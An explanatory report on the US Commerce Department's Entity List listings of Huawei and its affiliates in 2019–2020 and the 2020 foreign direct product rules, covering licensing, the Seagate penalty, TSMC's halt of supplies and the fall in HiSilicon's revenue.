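# Huawei and its affiliates on the US Entity List, 2019–2020

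## The Entity List and the three rounds of Huawei listings

Huawei Technologies, based in Shenzhen, China, sells telecommunications equipment and smartphones and designs its own chips. On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, a list of foreign parties to which exports need a licence, even if the same goods could go to other buyers without one. The department added 68 of Huawei's non-US affiliates on the same day, 46 more in August 2019 and another 38 in August 2020. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, runs the list under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

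In 2020 BIS also extended its rules to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped supplying Huawei. The 2020 rules applied only to companies already on the Entity List. They covered different goods from the listings and began a year later.

### What a listing does

A listing restricts what others may send to a company but does not stop the company from selling. Other parts of the US government dealt with purchases of Huawei equipment. In November 2019, for example, the Federal Communications Commission barred American carriers from spending a federal telecoms subsidy on it.

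An exporter dealing with Huawei needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR, meaning any item that US export rules cover because of its origin, its US content or the technology used to make it. This applies whether the item leaves the United States, moves between two foreign countries or changes hands inside one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) sets terms for Huawei that are about as strict as the list allows. The requirement extends to ordinary goods that most foreign buyers can have without a licence, and the standing exemptions, called licence exceptions, do not apply. BIS can still approve applications, so the listing is not an embargo, but it reviews them under a presumption of denial, which means it refuses a licence unless there is a strong reason to grant it.

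The End-User Review Committee, made up of the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury, makes these decisions. It can add an entry by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove or change one, so a single agency can block a removal that all the others support. To list a party, the committee needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. It does not need a court's finding, and BIS does not have to invite public comment beforehand. The first Huawei rule took effect five days before it appeared in the Federal Register, with an exception for goods already on their way to port.

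HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design subsidiary, depends on foundries such as TSMC to manufacture the chips it designs. The foundries depend on American toolmakers for much of their equipment and software, and the toolmakers depend on the foundries as customers. The listing stopped American suppliers from shipping to HiSilicon without a licence, but chips made in Taiwan to HiSilicon's designs were not necessarily subject to the EAR. BIS closed that gap only in 2020, through the foreign direct product rule.

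### The grounds, Huawei's reply and the verdict

BIS gave different reasons for listing Huawei and its affiliates. For Huawei, it cited an indictment in the federal court for the Eastern District of New York, in Brooklyn, where prosecutors had charged the company on 13 counts. They alleged that Huawei had knowingly caused goods, technology and banking services to go from the United States to Iran without the required licence from the Treasury's sanctions office. They also alleged that Huawei and an affiliate based in Iran had conspired to obstruct that office by deceit. In a later version of the indictment, the Department of Justice described Skycom, a company registered in Hong Kong that operated mostly in Iran, as functioning as Huawei's subsidiary there.

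BIS argued that Huawei would use its affiliates to evade the restrictions on itself unless they were also subject to a licence requirement. It cited the indictment's account of deceptive and obstructive acts by Huawei and companies acting for it. BIS repeated this argument in the later rounds and made no separate allegation against any of the 84 companies it added in them. The concern was reasonable, since an exporter could otherwise have sold to a sister company. But it applies equally to every subsidiary Huawei has or might set up, so it does not explain why BIS named these companies and left out others.

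Huawei pleaded not guilty and called itself "a prosecutorial target in search of a crime", as quoted in JURIST's *US federal judge rejects bid to dismiss criminal charges against Huawei* (2025). Prosecutors had added racketeering and trade-secret charges in 2020, and Judge Ann Donnelly let the case go to trial. On 24 November 2026, after a trial of more than two months, the jury found Huawei guilty on 10 of 12 counts. According to Freifeld's *China's Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business* (2026), these included sanctions violations, bank fraud and conspiring to steal trade secrets. The jury acquitted Huawei of racketeering conspiracy and conspiring to obstruct justice.

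Huawei rejected the verdict, as CNA's *China's Huawei says US conviction 'without legal or factual merit'* (2026) reports. At trial, its lawyers had argued that the banks knew about its business in Iran, and that the government had built a grand conspiracy out of isolated wrongdoing by a few of its more than 200,000 employees. One of them, Brian Heberlig, told Sisak and Neumeister (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*, that the company would appeal. Sentencing is due on 14 September 2027, according to CNN, as cited in The Dispute Index's *Huawei's US conviction* (2026).

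A jury has now accepted the ground on which BIS listed Huawei itself, seven and a half years after the listing. Its findings on the evasion argument were more mixed. It rejected the obstruction charge but accepted that Huawei had deceived its banks about Iran. The verdict does not change the list, and even if Huawei appealed successfully, it would stay on the list until the committee voted unanimously to remove it.

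### The three rounds

The 68 affiliates listed in May 2019 came from across the group. Thirty-five were in mainland China, including the main HiSilicon company and two others with HiSilicon in their names, the handset makers, and the software and service companies. BIS also listed a small-loan company in Shenzhen, a training school and several investment companies. These were unlikely to be large buyers of American components, so only the risk of evasion explains their listing. Six affiliates were in Hong Kong. The other 27 were mostly national sales and service companies, in countries from Belgium and Bolivia to Vietnam, but they included two companies in the British Virgin Islands, Proven Glory and Proven Honour.

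The second round took effect on 19 August 2019. Of its 46 affiliates, 24 were outside China, most of them in countries where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had listed none in May, such as Australia, France, India, Mexico, Russia and Sweden. The mainland companies in BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List and Revision of Entries* (2019) lean towards research and include Huawei's institutes in Beijing, Chengdu, Hangzhou and Xi'an, a materials laboratory and two more HiSilicon units. BIS also added the Centre for Integrated Photonics in Britain.

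A year later, on 17 August 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) added 38 affiliates, 22 of them units of Huawei Cloud. Eight of the cloud units were in mainland China and the rest were in places such as Berlin, Hong Kong, Mexico and Singapore. Another twelve affiliates were OpenLabs, the centres where Huawei develops and tests products with its customers and partners. The other four were Toga Networks in Israel and Huawei companies in Düsseldorf, Morocco and the United Kingdom. The same document also ended the temporary general license and widened the foreign direct product rule, so an effect dated to August 2020 could reflect any of these three changes.

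All three rounds cover only affiliates outside the United States. They therefore omit Huawei Device USA and the research company Futurewei, American subsidiaries that prosecutors indicted alongside their parent.

### The temporary general license

The listing did not apply in full for its first fifteen months. On 22 May 2019 BIS published a temporary general license that let some dealings with the listed Huawei companies continue. It covered only transactions that would have been lawful without a specific licence before 16 May 2019, and exporters who relied on it had to certify that they qualified and keep records. BIS renewed it for short periods at a time and extended it to the affiliates added in August 2019.

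By 2020 the license mainly allowed companies to keep existing networks and equipment running, to support handsets and home equipment that customers already had, and to work with Huawei on cybersecurity research and vulnerability disclosure. An earlier permission for work in standards organisations had lapsed, and BIS covered that work with a separate exemption in June 2020.

The license covered only equipment that was already in use. Some companies asked BIS to include newer equipment, but it refused, saying the license was meant to give customers time to find other suppliers. The license therefore eased the effects of the listing considerably for a rural phone company with Huawei base stations, but hardly at all for a chipmaker hoping to sell parts for next year's handset. This difference matters for any estimate of the listing's effects between May 2019 and August 2020.

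In March 2020 BIS asked the public whether it should keep extending the license, and received 25 comments. All 13 from companies and trade associations supported an extension. The other 12, from individuals or anonymous writers, were hostile to Huawei, and most wanted the license ended immediately. The strongest practical argument for an extension concerned rural carriers, up to a quarter of which used Huawei equipment, according to one trade association. Congress had authorised $1 billion to replace such equipment, but the work was slow. Other commenters warned that phones without security updates would put their owners, and the networks they used, at risk.

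BIS accepted the point about security but little else. It had warned in May 2020 that the license might not continue beyond 13 August, and the rule of 17 August removed it. The rule kept only the cybersecurity permission, as a permanent exemption in a new footnote 2 to the Entity List. Companies can still send Huawei whatever is needed for vulnerability research and disclosure without a license, but they can no longer rely on a general permission to maintain networks or support handsets.

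### Counting entities and entries

The three rounds listed 152 affiliates, or 153 entities counting Huawei itself. Each entity is one named company or unit. The number of entries is lower because an entry is one row of the list and can hold several companies.

In May 2019 BIS listed 69 Huawei companies, each in its own row. In August it added 46 affiliates, giving 27 their own rows and putting the other 19 in Huawei's row. It also moved three mainland affiliates from their own rows into Huawei's, explaining that this would make Huawei companies easier for exporters to identify. That left 93 rows (69 + 27 − 3), the same figure BIS gave in its May 2020 rule. The instructions in the August 2020 rule also list 93 rows, because BIS had to amend every existing Huawei row to add the cybersecurity exemption.

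The 38 additions of August 2020 brought the total to 131 distinct entries in 132 rows, because Huawei Cloud Hong Kong appears twice. BIS explained that it was now placing Hong Kong companies under the heading for China because the president had suspended Hong Kong's separate treatment in July 2020. Its instructions add the company under China and then again under Hong Kong, where the six older Hong Kong affiliates had stayed. This looks like a drafting slip.

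| Round | Mainland China | Hong Kong | Elsewhere | Entities added | Entries after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2019 | 36, with Huawei | 6 | 27 | 69 | 69 |
| 19 August 2019 | 22 | 0 | 24 | 46 | 93 |
| 17 August 2020 | 9 | 1 | 28 | 38 | 131 |
| Total | 67 | 7 | 79 | 153 | 131 |

Locations follow the headings in BIS's lists of additions. The 19 affiliates in Huawei's row count as mainland companies because the row is under China. The two British Virgin Islands companies count as "elsewhere" because BIS listed them under the United Kingdom. The one company in Taiwan also counts as "elsewhere".

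A tally of "Chinese firms on the Entity List" can therefore count Huawei in at least four ways: as 1 corporate group, 67 named companies in mainland China (74 with Hong Kong), 131 entries across all locations, or 153 named entities. None of these is wrong, but a total that mixes them or does not state which it uses is hard to interpret, because the choice can change the count for Huawei alone by as much as 152.

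Growth over time depends even more on the counting method. Counting only the rows under the China heading gives 36 for Huawei in May 2019 and 36 again that August, because three rows were added and three were removed, even though BIS had just named 22 more mainland companies. After August 2020 the same method gives 46, including one in Hong Kong. The entity count is a better measure of the licence requirement's reach, because a company listed within Huawei's row is subject to the same licence requirement as a company with its own row.

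Matching by name also causes errors. The parent company in Shenzhen and a separate affiliate in Hong Kong are both named Huawei Technologies Co. Ltd., apart from a comma, so a program that deletes duplicates may well merge them. "Huawei Software Technologies Co., Ltd." is both a listed company in Nanjing and an alias of Huawei's main British company.

### The 2025 rule on majority-owned subsidiaries

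The number of Huawei affiliates listed matters because, for most of the list's history, BIS has had to name each company it wanted to cover. An unlisted subsidiary was a separate company, so the listing required a licence for a sale to it only if a listed company was also a party to the deal or the end user. Huawei could open a new subsidiary faster than an interagency committee could vote to list it. BIS added Huawei's cloud units to the list fifteen months after it added their parent.

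On 30 September 2025 BIS published a rule extending the licence requirement to any foreign company in which listed companies hold 50 per cent or more, directly or through other companies. The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. BIS gave no reason for the extra two months. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) connects them with the trade truce, which is plausible given how short the extension is.

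As of December 2026, the rule is suspended, and Huawei's affiliates are still listed individually. If the suspension ends, most of them will no longer need to be named. A new Huawei Cloud company at least half owned by Huawei would fall under the licence requirement without a vote to list it, and 153 would be the minimum number of Huawei companies covered.

The work would pass from BIS to exporters, who would have to find out who owns their customers. That can be hard, because they would have to trace share transfers through private companies in several jurisdictions. According to the Department of Justice, for example, Skycom's shares moved from one Huawei subsidiary to another in November 2007. BIS would still need to name any company that Huawei influenced with a stake of less than half.

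## The 2020 rules on chips made abroad with US technology

The licence requirement for listed Huawei companies covered only items subject to the EAR, and in 2019 chips made in Taiwan usually were not. BIS changed this with two rules, which took effect on 15 May and 17 August 2020. The last round of listings and the end of the temporary general license also came on 17 August.

### The gap in the 2019 listings

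Before May 2020, a chip made abroad could become subject to the EAR through its US content or through the technology used to produce it. Under the content test, an item going to China is subject to the EAR if controlled US components, software and technology make up more than 25 per cent of its value, a threshold called *de minimis*. The test counts only what goes into the product, not the equipment used to make it, so a phone processor made on American machines by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC would usually be well below the threshold.

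The other route was the foreign direct product rule, which makes some foreign items subject to the EAR because their makers used US technology or software, or equipment derived from it. In 2019, whether the rule applied depended on how the United States controlled the technology and the finished item, and on where the item was going, as the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020) explains. It covered only items controlled for national security reasons and certain military and space goods, so it did not cover an ordinary phone processor.

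HiSilicon could therefore still send a finished design to TSMC, which could make the chips on American equipment and ship them to Huawei without a license from BIS.

### The rule of 15 May 2020

BIS wrote the new control specifically for Huawei, adding footnote 1 to the Entity List and attaching it to every Huawei entry. A foreign-made item now needed a licence if it met the criteria in either of the footnote's two paragraphs and the seller knew it was destined for a listed Huawei company. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller could not avoid the rule by not asking where the item was going.

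Paragraph (a) covered items that a listed Huawei company produced or developed, if they were the direct product of specified technology or software subject to the EAR. BIS's example was a chip design that Huawei creates with electronic design automation software, which engineers use to lay out and check circuits.

Paragraph (b) covered chips that met two conditions. The chip had to be a direct product of technology or software that Huawei had produced or developed, such as a HiSilicon design. It also had to come from a foreign plant whose essential equipment was a direct product of specified US technology or software. That equipment could itself be foreign-made, and BIS counted testing machines as essential.

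Paragraph (b) mattered more for TSMC. Paragraph (a) alone would probably not have stopped the foundry from using a HiSilicon design, because a design that HiSilicon sends to Taiwan is not on its way to a listed Huawei company. Paragraph (b) required a licence for sending the finished chips back.

Both paragraphs of the rule relied on the same 16 classes of technology and software for electronics, computing and telecommunications. These included low-level classes such as 3E991, from a group that one industry commenter called "otherwise nonsensitive", so the rule extended to plants with quite ordinary equipment derived from American technology.

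But Huawei could still buy a standard chip designed by another company, even one made on the same production line as HiSilicon's chips. The phrase "destined to" also left some doubt about whether the rule covered chips that a foundry shipped to an independent firm assembling equipment for Huawei.

### What changed on 17 August 2020

The August rule removed the condition that Huawei be the designer or producer. A foreign-made item that met the technology or plant test now needed a licence in either of two situations. The first was when the seller knew that the item would go into a part, component or piece of equipment that a listed Huawei company made, bought or ordered, or would be used to develop or produce one. The second was when the seller knew that a listed Huawei company was a party to the deal, for example as purchaser, intermediate recipient or end user. BIS also specified that the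 rule covered both finished and unfinished wafers, the silicon discs on which foundries make chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented these changes partly as a response to industry. It had received eleven comments on the May rule, one of them confidential and one off topic. Some commenters warned that Huawei could still buy foreign items made with US technology, and BIS agreed that this disadvantaged sellers whose comparable goods were already subject to the Export Administration Regulations.

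Another commenter pointed out that several companies often develop a chip together, which made it hard to tell whether Huawei had designed it. The commenter wanted BIS to exempt chips that Huawei had not wholly or primarily developed, and those for which it had only supplied requirements. BIS agreed that the test was difficult, but responded by applying the rule regardless of who had designed the chip, so far more chips needed a licence.

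BIS refused most of the other requests:

- One association asked it to exempt older technology, such as equipment several generations behind the state of the art, and suggested a cut-off for analogue and mixed-signal chips made on processes such as 28, 65 and 130 nanometres. BIS replied that the government had considered a technical threshold before May and had decided that it needed to review all transactions.
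- A commenter wanted a definition of "essential" equipment. BIS answered that any equipment in the specified classes counts if it is involved in any stage of production, from product engineering to quality assurance.
- Another proposed that, if the aim was to stop Huawei designing its own chips, BIS should license American companies to sell it non-sensitive substitutes that were readily available abroad. BIS would promise only to treat American and foreign goods alike, under a presumption of denial.

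Companies also asked how BIS could expect them to investigate the supply and design chains of all their customers and suppliers. BIS referred them to its definition of "knowledge" and its guidance on knowing one's customer. Under the new test, companies no longer had to find out who had designed a chip, but they still had to find out where it would end up.

### Three chips under three sets of rules

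The table applies the rules to three chips that Huawei might buy for a phone. MediaTek is a Taiwanese company that, like HiSilicon, designs processors and has foundries make them, but it sells them to many phone makers. The example assumes that:

- each chip is made outside the United States and has no more than 25 per cent controlled US content;
- none falls within the older foreign direct product rule;
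- each factory has at least one essential machine that derives from the specified US technology;
- Huawei contributed no technology or software to the MediaTek or memory chip;
- the seller knows that the buyer is a listed Huawei company, and no grace period applies.

| Chip | 2019 listing alone | Rule of 15 May 2020 | Rule of 17 August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiSilicon phone processor made by TSMC | No licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
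| Standard MediaTek processor made by TSMC | No licence needed | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| Memory chip made in South Korea | No licence needed | No licence needed | Licence needed |

Any of the three chips would have needed a licence from the date of the listing if it had contained more than 25 per cent controlled US content. The May rule would have covered MediaTek's processor if the company had built it with Huawei's technology. A memory chip would fall outside even the August rule if its maker used none of the specified US technology, software or equipment, but that would be hard to achieve because a single testing machine of the specified kind is enough to bring the chip under the rule.

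Huawei lost access to HiSilicon's own processors under the May 2020 rule, and to standard chips as a replacement under the August rule. The 2019 listing caused neither loss, although the 2020 rules would not have applied to Huawei without it.

### The grace period and the 5G threshold

Chips take months to make, so BIS allowed foundries to finish some of what they had started. Under the May rule, chips covered by paragraph (b) needed no new licence if production had begun before 15 May and they shipped by 14 September 2020. BIS kept the September deadline in its August rule, and chips that only the August rule covered had to be in production before 17 August. A foundry making HiSilicon's designs had about four months to finish and ship chips already in production, while a supplier of standard chips had four weeks. One commenter had asked for an extension to 15 November to fit a more realistic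 production cycle, but BIS refused because no other producer had asked.

BIS also softened its review policy for less advanced goods. In August it added a note to footnote 1 that provides for case-by-case review of foreign-made items that can support telecoms systems, equipment and devices only below the 5G level, such as 4G or 3G. All other applications under the footnote face a presumption of denial. Industry had sought an exemption for older chips, which would have removed the need for a licence. The note only improved the chances of getting one. Eligibility for case-by-case review depended on what a chip could do in a network, so a chip did not qualify merely because it was made with an old process.

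### Licences in practice

BIS's decisions varied much more than its written policy. It began approving licences for sales to Huawei in November 2019, when Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross put the number of requests at about 290 (Leonard and King, 2019, *Some Huawei U.S. Suppliers Get Commerce Okay to Resume Business, Others Denied*). In 2020 it allowed Intel and Qualcomm to sell Huawei certain chips, according to LexBlog.

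Days before President Trump left office in January 2021, his administration told suppliers, including Intel, that it was revoking some licences and intended to reject dozens of applications. TechCentral cites a Commerce Department document dated 13 January that recorded 116 denied applications worth $119 billion and four approvals worth $20 million.

A congressional committee released very different figures that October. From 9 November 2020 to 20 April 2021, BIS approved 113 licences for Huawei worth more than $61 billion, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* (2021). MalaysiaNow (2021) puts the approval rate at 69 per cent. That implies about 164 applications and at most about 51 denials, less than half the number in the January document. The January figure may include notices of an intention to deny, which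 applicants can contest before a final decision. Either way, the two sets of figures cannot be combined.

The $61 billion is the maximum that the licences allowed suppliers to ship over several years, and actual sales may have been much lower. The totals also do not separate licences required by the 2019 listing from those required only by the 2020 rules. The Commerce Department told Congress that its approvals for Huawei included exercise equipment and office furniture, which almost certainly needed licences only because of the listing.

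Several larger totals cover all listed companies in China and cannot be used for Huawei alone. *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023) reports that BIS denied 8 per cent of licences in the first quarter of 2022. BIS looks much stricter when measured by value over a longer period. *Biden has cancelled eight Huawei licences in 2024, document shows* (Alper, 2024) reports that BIS approved $335 billion of the $880 billion in applications from 2018 to 2023, or 38 per cent. Two-thirds of that approved value came in 2021. The periods differ, and a few very large refusals can also lower the approval rate by value while barely affecting the rate by number.

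The Biden administration at first kept the policy it had inherited. In August 2021 Reuters reported approvals for chips used in vehicle components such as video screens, according to a 2023 letter from the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Alan Estevez, the Commerce under secretary responsible for BIS, told the committee in February 2023 that the policy still allowed "things below 5G, below cloud-level", but was under review, according to the National Law Review. By then the administration had stopped renewing some suppliers' licences, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AppleMagazine's *US BLOCKS EXPORT LICENSE RENEWALS FOR CHINA'S HUAWEI*. LexBlog expected BIS to start denying most or all Huawei applications, including those for goods below the 5G level.

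In April 2024 two Republicans in Congress, Senator Rubio and Representative Stefanik (2024), urged the Commerce Department to revoke Huawei's remaining licences immediately. On 7 May it revoked licences held by Intel and Qualcomm. These had covered goods below the 5G threshold (Clarke, *Intel, Qualcomm confirm immediate US ban on chip sales to Huawei*).

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2024), a notice to investors, refers only to "a customer in China" and to consumer-related items. Intel still expected quarterly revenue between $12.5 billion and $13.5 billion, but now below the midpoint of that range. Qualcomm left its forecast unchanged, according to Fox Business' *US blocks some Intel, Qualcomm exports to China over Beijing's objections*. The revocations were therefore a modest loss for both companies. Alper reports that the department had revoked eight Huawei licences that year by early July, but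 does not say how many remained.

As of December 2026, the listed Huawei companies still need licences, and no later official count of approvals for Huawei appears to be public. The administration relaxed its review policy for some advanced chips in January 2026, but this did not remove Huawei from the Entity List. In May 2025, BIS also warned of possible export control violations tied to the use of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, according to Miller & Chevalier.

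### The Seagate penalty

In the main enforcement case, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fined the American manufacturer Seagate and its Singapore subsidiary $300 million in April 2023 for supplying Huawei with hard disk drives without a licence. The agency's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023) calls this its largest standalone administrative penalty.

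Between August 2020 and September 2021, Seagate sent about 7.4 million foreign-made drives, worth about $1.1 billion, to Huawei companies or as part of deals involving them. BIS counted 429 violations. The only two other companies able to make such drives had publicly stopped selling to Huawei, which left Seagate as its sole supplier. Seagate announced in September 2020 that it would continue selling to Huawei. It later signed a long-term agreement for more than 5 million drives and extended Huawei over $1 billion in credit.

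The Seagate case depends on the August rule, because the May rule would not have applied to the company's drives, which were not based on Huawei technology. BIS argued that the drives came from plants with equipment derived from US technology, and its enforcement director told companies to check their whole manufacturing process for such equipment.

Seagate admitted the conduct as part of the settlement. BIS required several years of audits and imposed a five-year order denying Seagate export privileges, which it suspended. The fine was more than twice BIS's estimate of Seagate's net profit on the sales, so the company lost money by ignoring the rule. But BIS imposed the fine about nineteen months after the last shipment, when Huawei already had the drives.

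### The case for the rules and the objections

BIS argued that Huawei was using American technology to design and make abroad what it could no longer freely buy from the United States. On this view, the 2019 listing penalised American suppliers without denying Huawei much, because a foreign company could sell it a comparable chip made with American tools. The argument about unequal treatment is strong, and it explains why BIS extended the rule beyond HiSilicon's designs in August, but it does not show that every chip the rule covers matters to national security. BIS said it wanted to review the sale of a 130-nanometre signal chip but never explained what risk the chip posed.

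Chipmakers objected mainly to the breadth of the rules and the cost of complying with them. In practice, the Intel and Qualcomm licences allowed much of what chipmakers had proposed on American substitutes, but only for goods below 5G. BIS could revoke these licences overnight, so suppliers could not rely on them when planning products years ahead. The rules also gave foreign manufacturers a reason to replace American equipment wherever they could, although replacing only some of it would not help them avoid the rules because essential equipment was defined so broadly.

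AppleMagazine reports that China's government accused Washington of pursuing "technology hegemony". The accusation has some force against the 2020 rules in particular, because they require American permission for a sale between a Taiwanese company and a Chinese one even if no American is a party to it and the chip never enters the United States. The American answer is that a seller who chose to use American technology can be held to conditions on its use. That is easier to accept for new equipment than for machines a foundry bought years before BIS imposed the condition.

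## The loss of TSMC and the fall of HiSilicon

HiSilicon relied on TSMC to make its most advanced chips, including the Kirin processors in Huawei's best phones. TSMC kept supplying them after the May 2019 listing until September 2020, when the grace period under the first of the 2020 rules ran out. HiSilicon's revenue collapsed the following year.

### Supply after the 2019 listing

A week after BIS listed Huawei, TSMC announced that it would keep shipping to HiSilicon for the rest of the year (Patterson, *TSMC to Keep Supplying Chips to Huawei*, 2019). TSMC spokeswoman Elizabeth Sun said the listing would not affect the shipments (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC Says It's Not Impacted By U.S. Ban Against Huawei*, 2019). India TV, quoting the Nikkei Asian Review, reports that the company considered its chips below the 25 per cent threshold for US content.

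Huawei then bought more from TSMC. In 2018 it accounted for less than 10 per cent of TSMC's revenue, since even the second-largest customer, after Apple, was below that level. In 2019 Huawei's share was 14 per cent. Part of that growth came before the listing in May, but the annual figures show no sign that the listing interrupted supply.

### Huawei's share of TSMC's revenue

TSMC does not name its largest customers, but it reports how much it earns from any that account for at least 10 per cent of revenue. Its 2020 annual report lists two. Customer A accounted for 23 per cent of revenue in 2019 and 25 per cent in 2020, and Customer B for 14 per cent and 12 per cent. Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020) identifies Huawei as the customer with 14 per cent and Apple as the largest.

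Some press reports, including *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September* (Frumusanu, 2020), instead give Huawei's share as 23 per cent. That is the share of Customer A, which cannot be Huawei because its share rose to 26 per cent in 2021, after TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei.

In its 2022 annual report, TSMC attributes 12 per cent of revenue in 2020 and 10 per cent in 2021 to its second-largest customer, but this was a different company in each year. The 2020 customer fell below the reporting threshold in 2021, so the figures do not show a gradual decline in sales to Huawei.

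| Year | TSMC's revenue (NT$ billion) | From the customer identified as Huawei (NT$ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,070.0 | 152.9 | 14% |
| 2020 | 1,339.3 | 167.4 | 12% |
| 2021 | 1,587.4 | Not reported | Below 10% |

The amounts and percentages come from TSMC's filings. Press reports link them to Huawei, which fits the timing of the cutoff. For 2021, the filings show only that the share was below 10 per cent. It was probably about zero, because Taiwan News reports that TSMC says it has shipped nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020.

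### The halt in 2020

TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after 15 May 2020, the day the first rule took effect, and started no new production for it. At TSMC's annual meeting in June, its chairman, Mark Liu, said the company would apply for a US licence to supply Huawei once the public comment period on the rule ended in mid-July, according to China Economic Review.

TSMC made the halt public on 16 July, when its finance chief, Wendell Huang, told analysts in TSMC's *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020) that the company did not plan to ship wafers to Huawei after 14 September. He said it was too early to be certain because BIS had not issued a final rule. Caixin reports that Liu did not say that day whether TSMC would still seek a licence. BIS tightened the rule on 17 August.

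TSMC could not realistically have avoided the rule by replacing its American equipment. On the July call, an analyst asked whether TSMC might build an advanced production line without American technology over the next five or ten years. An executive replied that progress would be extremely difficult without the best available tools, and that the company was not working on such a line.

### The stockpile and the last Kirin chips

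Huawei stockpiled chips before the deadline, but nobody has published a reliable count. Frumusanu mentions speculation about very large orders, and Fortune reported in August 2020 that it was unclear how long the stock would last.

TSMC's accounts are better evidence of stockpiling. Its revenue from Huawei rose by about 9 per cent in 2020, although deliveries ended in mid-September. That is about NT$19.7 billion a month over eight and a half months, roughly 55 per cent more than the NT$12.7 billion a month in 2019. Huawei's move to newer and more expensive chips accounts for part of the increase, but a rise of that size is hard to explain without stockpiling.

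Huawei seems to have run out of time to get all the chips it wanted for its newest processor. PhoneArena's *U.S. export rule change puts TSMC and Huawei in a bind* puts deliveries at 8.8 million of the 15 million 5-nanometre chips that Huawei had ordered. Neither company has confirmed the figure, so it is only a rough guide. If it is right, Huawei had enough of these chips for less than 4 per cent of the 240 million phones it shipped in 2019.

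Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, said at an industry event in Shenzhen on 7 August 2020 that production of the high-end Kirin chips would stop on 15 September and that "this year may be the last generation" of them, according to Fortune. Caixin reported that Huawei had already postponed the launch of its Mate 40 phones because of supply problems.

At that point Huawei still had an alternative in MediaTek. Brady Wang, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, told Fortune that MediaTek was an attractive partner because it was less exposed to American intervention. A week after the article appeared, the August rule extended the licence requirement to MediaTek's chips.

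### How TSMC replaced Huawei's orders

TSMC grew quickly despite losing a customer that had provided an eighth of its revenue. In July 2020 it expected its revenue for the year to rise by more than 20 per cent in US dollars, even with the new rules. Huang conceded that some short-term impact was inevitable, but said TSMC was making good progress in filling the capacity Huawei would leave.

By October it had raised the forecast to about 30 per cent. In TSMC's *Q3 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), Huang reported that capacity use was very high in almost all of the company's manufacturing processes. TSMC expected revenue to rise slightly in the fourth quarter, its first without Huawei.

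TSMC reported that its revenue in Taiwan dollars grew 25.2 per cent in 2020 and 18.5 per cent in 2021, its first full year without Huawei. Excluding Huawei's orders, revenue grew faster, by about 28 per cent in 2020 and, assuming no revenue from Huawei in 2021, about 35 per cent that year.

TSMC attributed the demand to 5G phones and high-performance computing, and customers were also stockpiling because they worried about supply. The cutoff cost TSMC little, partly because of its timing. In a weak market, TSMC would have had much more trouble filling the same production lines.

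### HiSilicon's revenue

In January 2022 the research firm Gartner (2022) estimated that HiSilicon's revenue had fallen from $8.2 billion in 2020 to around $1 billion in 2021. In April Gartner (2022) raised the 2021 figure to $1.5 billion, a fall of 81 per cent from 2020. The April estimate replaces the earlier one, but the revision was large relative to the total.

HiSilicon sells some chips to other companies, such as those for televisions and security cameras, but its main customer is its parent, Huawei. Huawei uses the Kirin, Kunpeng and Ascend chips in its own products (Pan, 2022, *China's semiconductor ambitions take a hit*). These chips have no market price, so anyone estimating HiSilicon's revenue has to decide what they are worth. Gartner did not explain in its announcements how it valued them.

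The $8.2 billion is therefore best understood as an estimate of the value of the chips HiSilicon supplied, only part of which was money from outside customers. The estimate is plausible because Huawei paid TSMC about $5.7 billion in 2020, according to TSMC's accounts, and a finished chip is worth more than its manufacturing alone. The $6.7 billion fall cannot be added to Huawei's own loss of revenue, because sales between a parent and its subsidiary cancel out in the group's accounts. Huawei's loss appears in those accounts as lower sales of phones and equipment.

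HiSilicon's fall did not come until 2021 because TSMC had delivered chips for most of 2020, at a faster rate than before, and Huawei could use its stock in the months after the cutoff. HiSilicon's first full year without new chips from TSMC was 2021.

Gartner calls the fall a direct result of US sanctions without separating the effect of the listing from that of the 2020 rules, but the timing makes it possible to distinguish them. BIS listed HiSilicon in May 2019, and TSMC's sales to Huawei rose in both 2019 and 2020. The fall came only after the May 2020 rule had stopped TSMC from making HiSilicon's designs.

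Other chip designers gained from Huawei's decline. Gartner reports that other Chinese phone makers took market share from Huawei and bought more 5G chips from suppliers such as Qualcomm and MediaTek. In the final figures, MediaTek's revenue grew 60 per cent in 2021 and Qualcomm's grew 53 per cent. Only part of this growth was due to Huawei's decline, because a global chip shortage was also raising prices.

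### The move to SMIC

Huawei's main replacement for TSMC was Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the largest foundry in mainland China. It was a poor substitute in 2020. Fortune described it as generations behind TSMC and unable to make Huawei's designs. SMIC also used American equipment, so under the 2020 rules it needed a licence for Huawei's chips, as TSMC did. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020.

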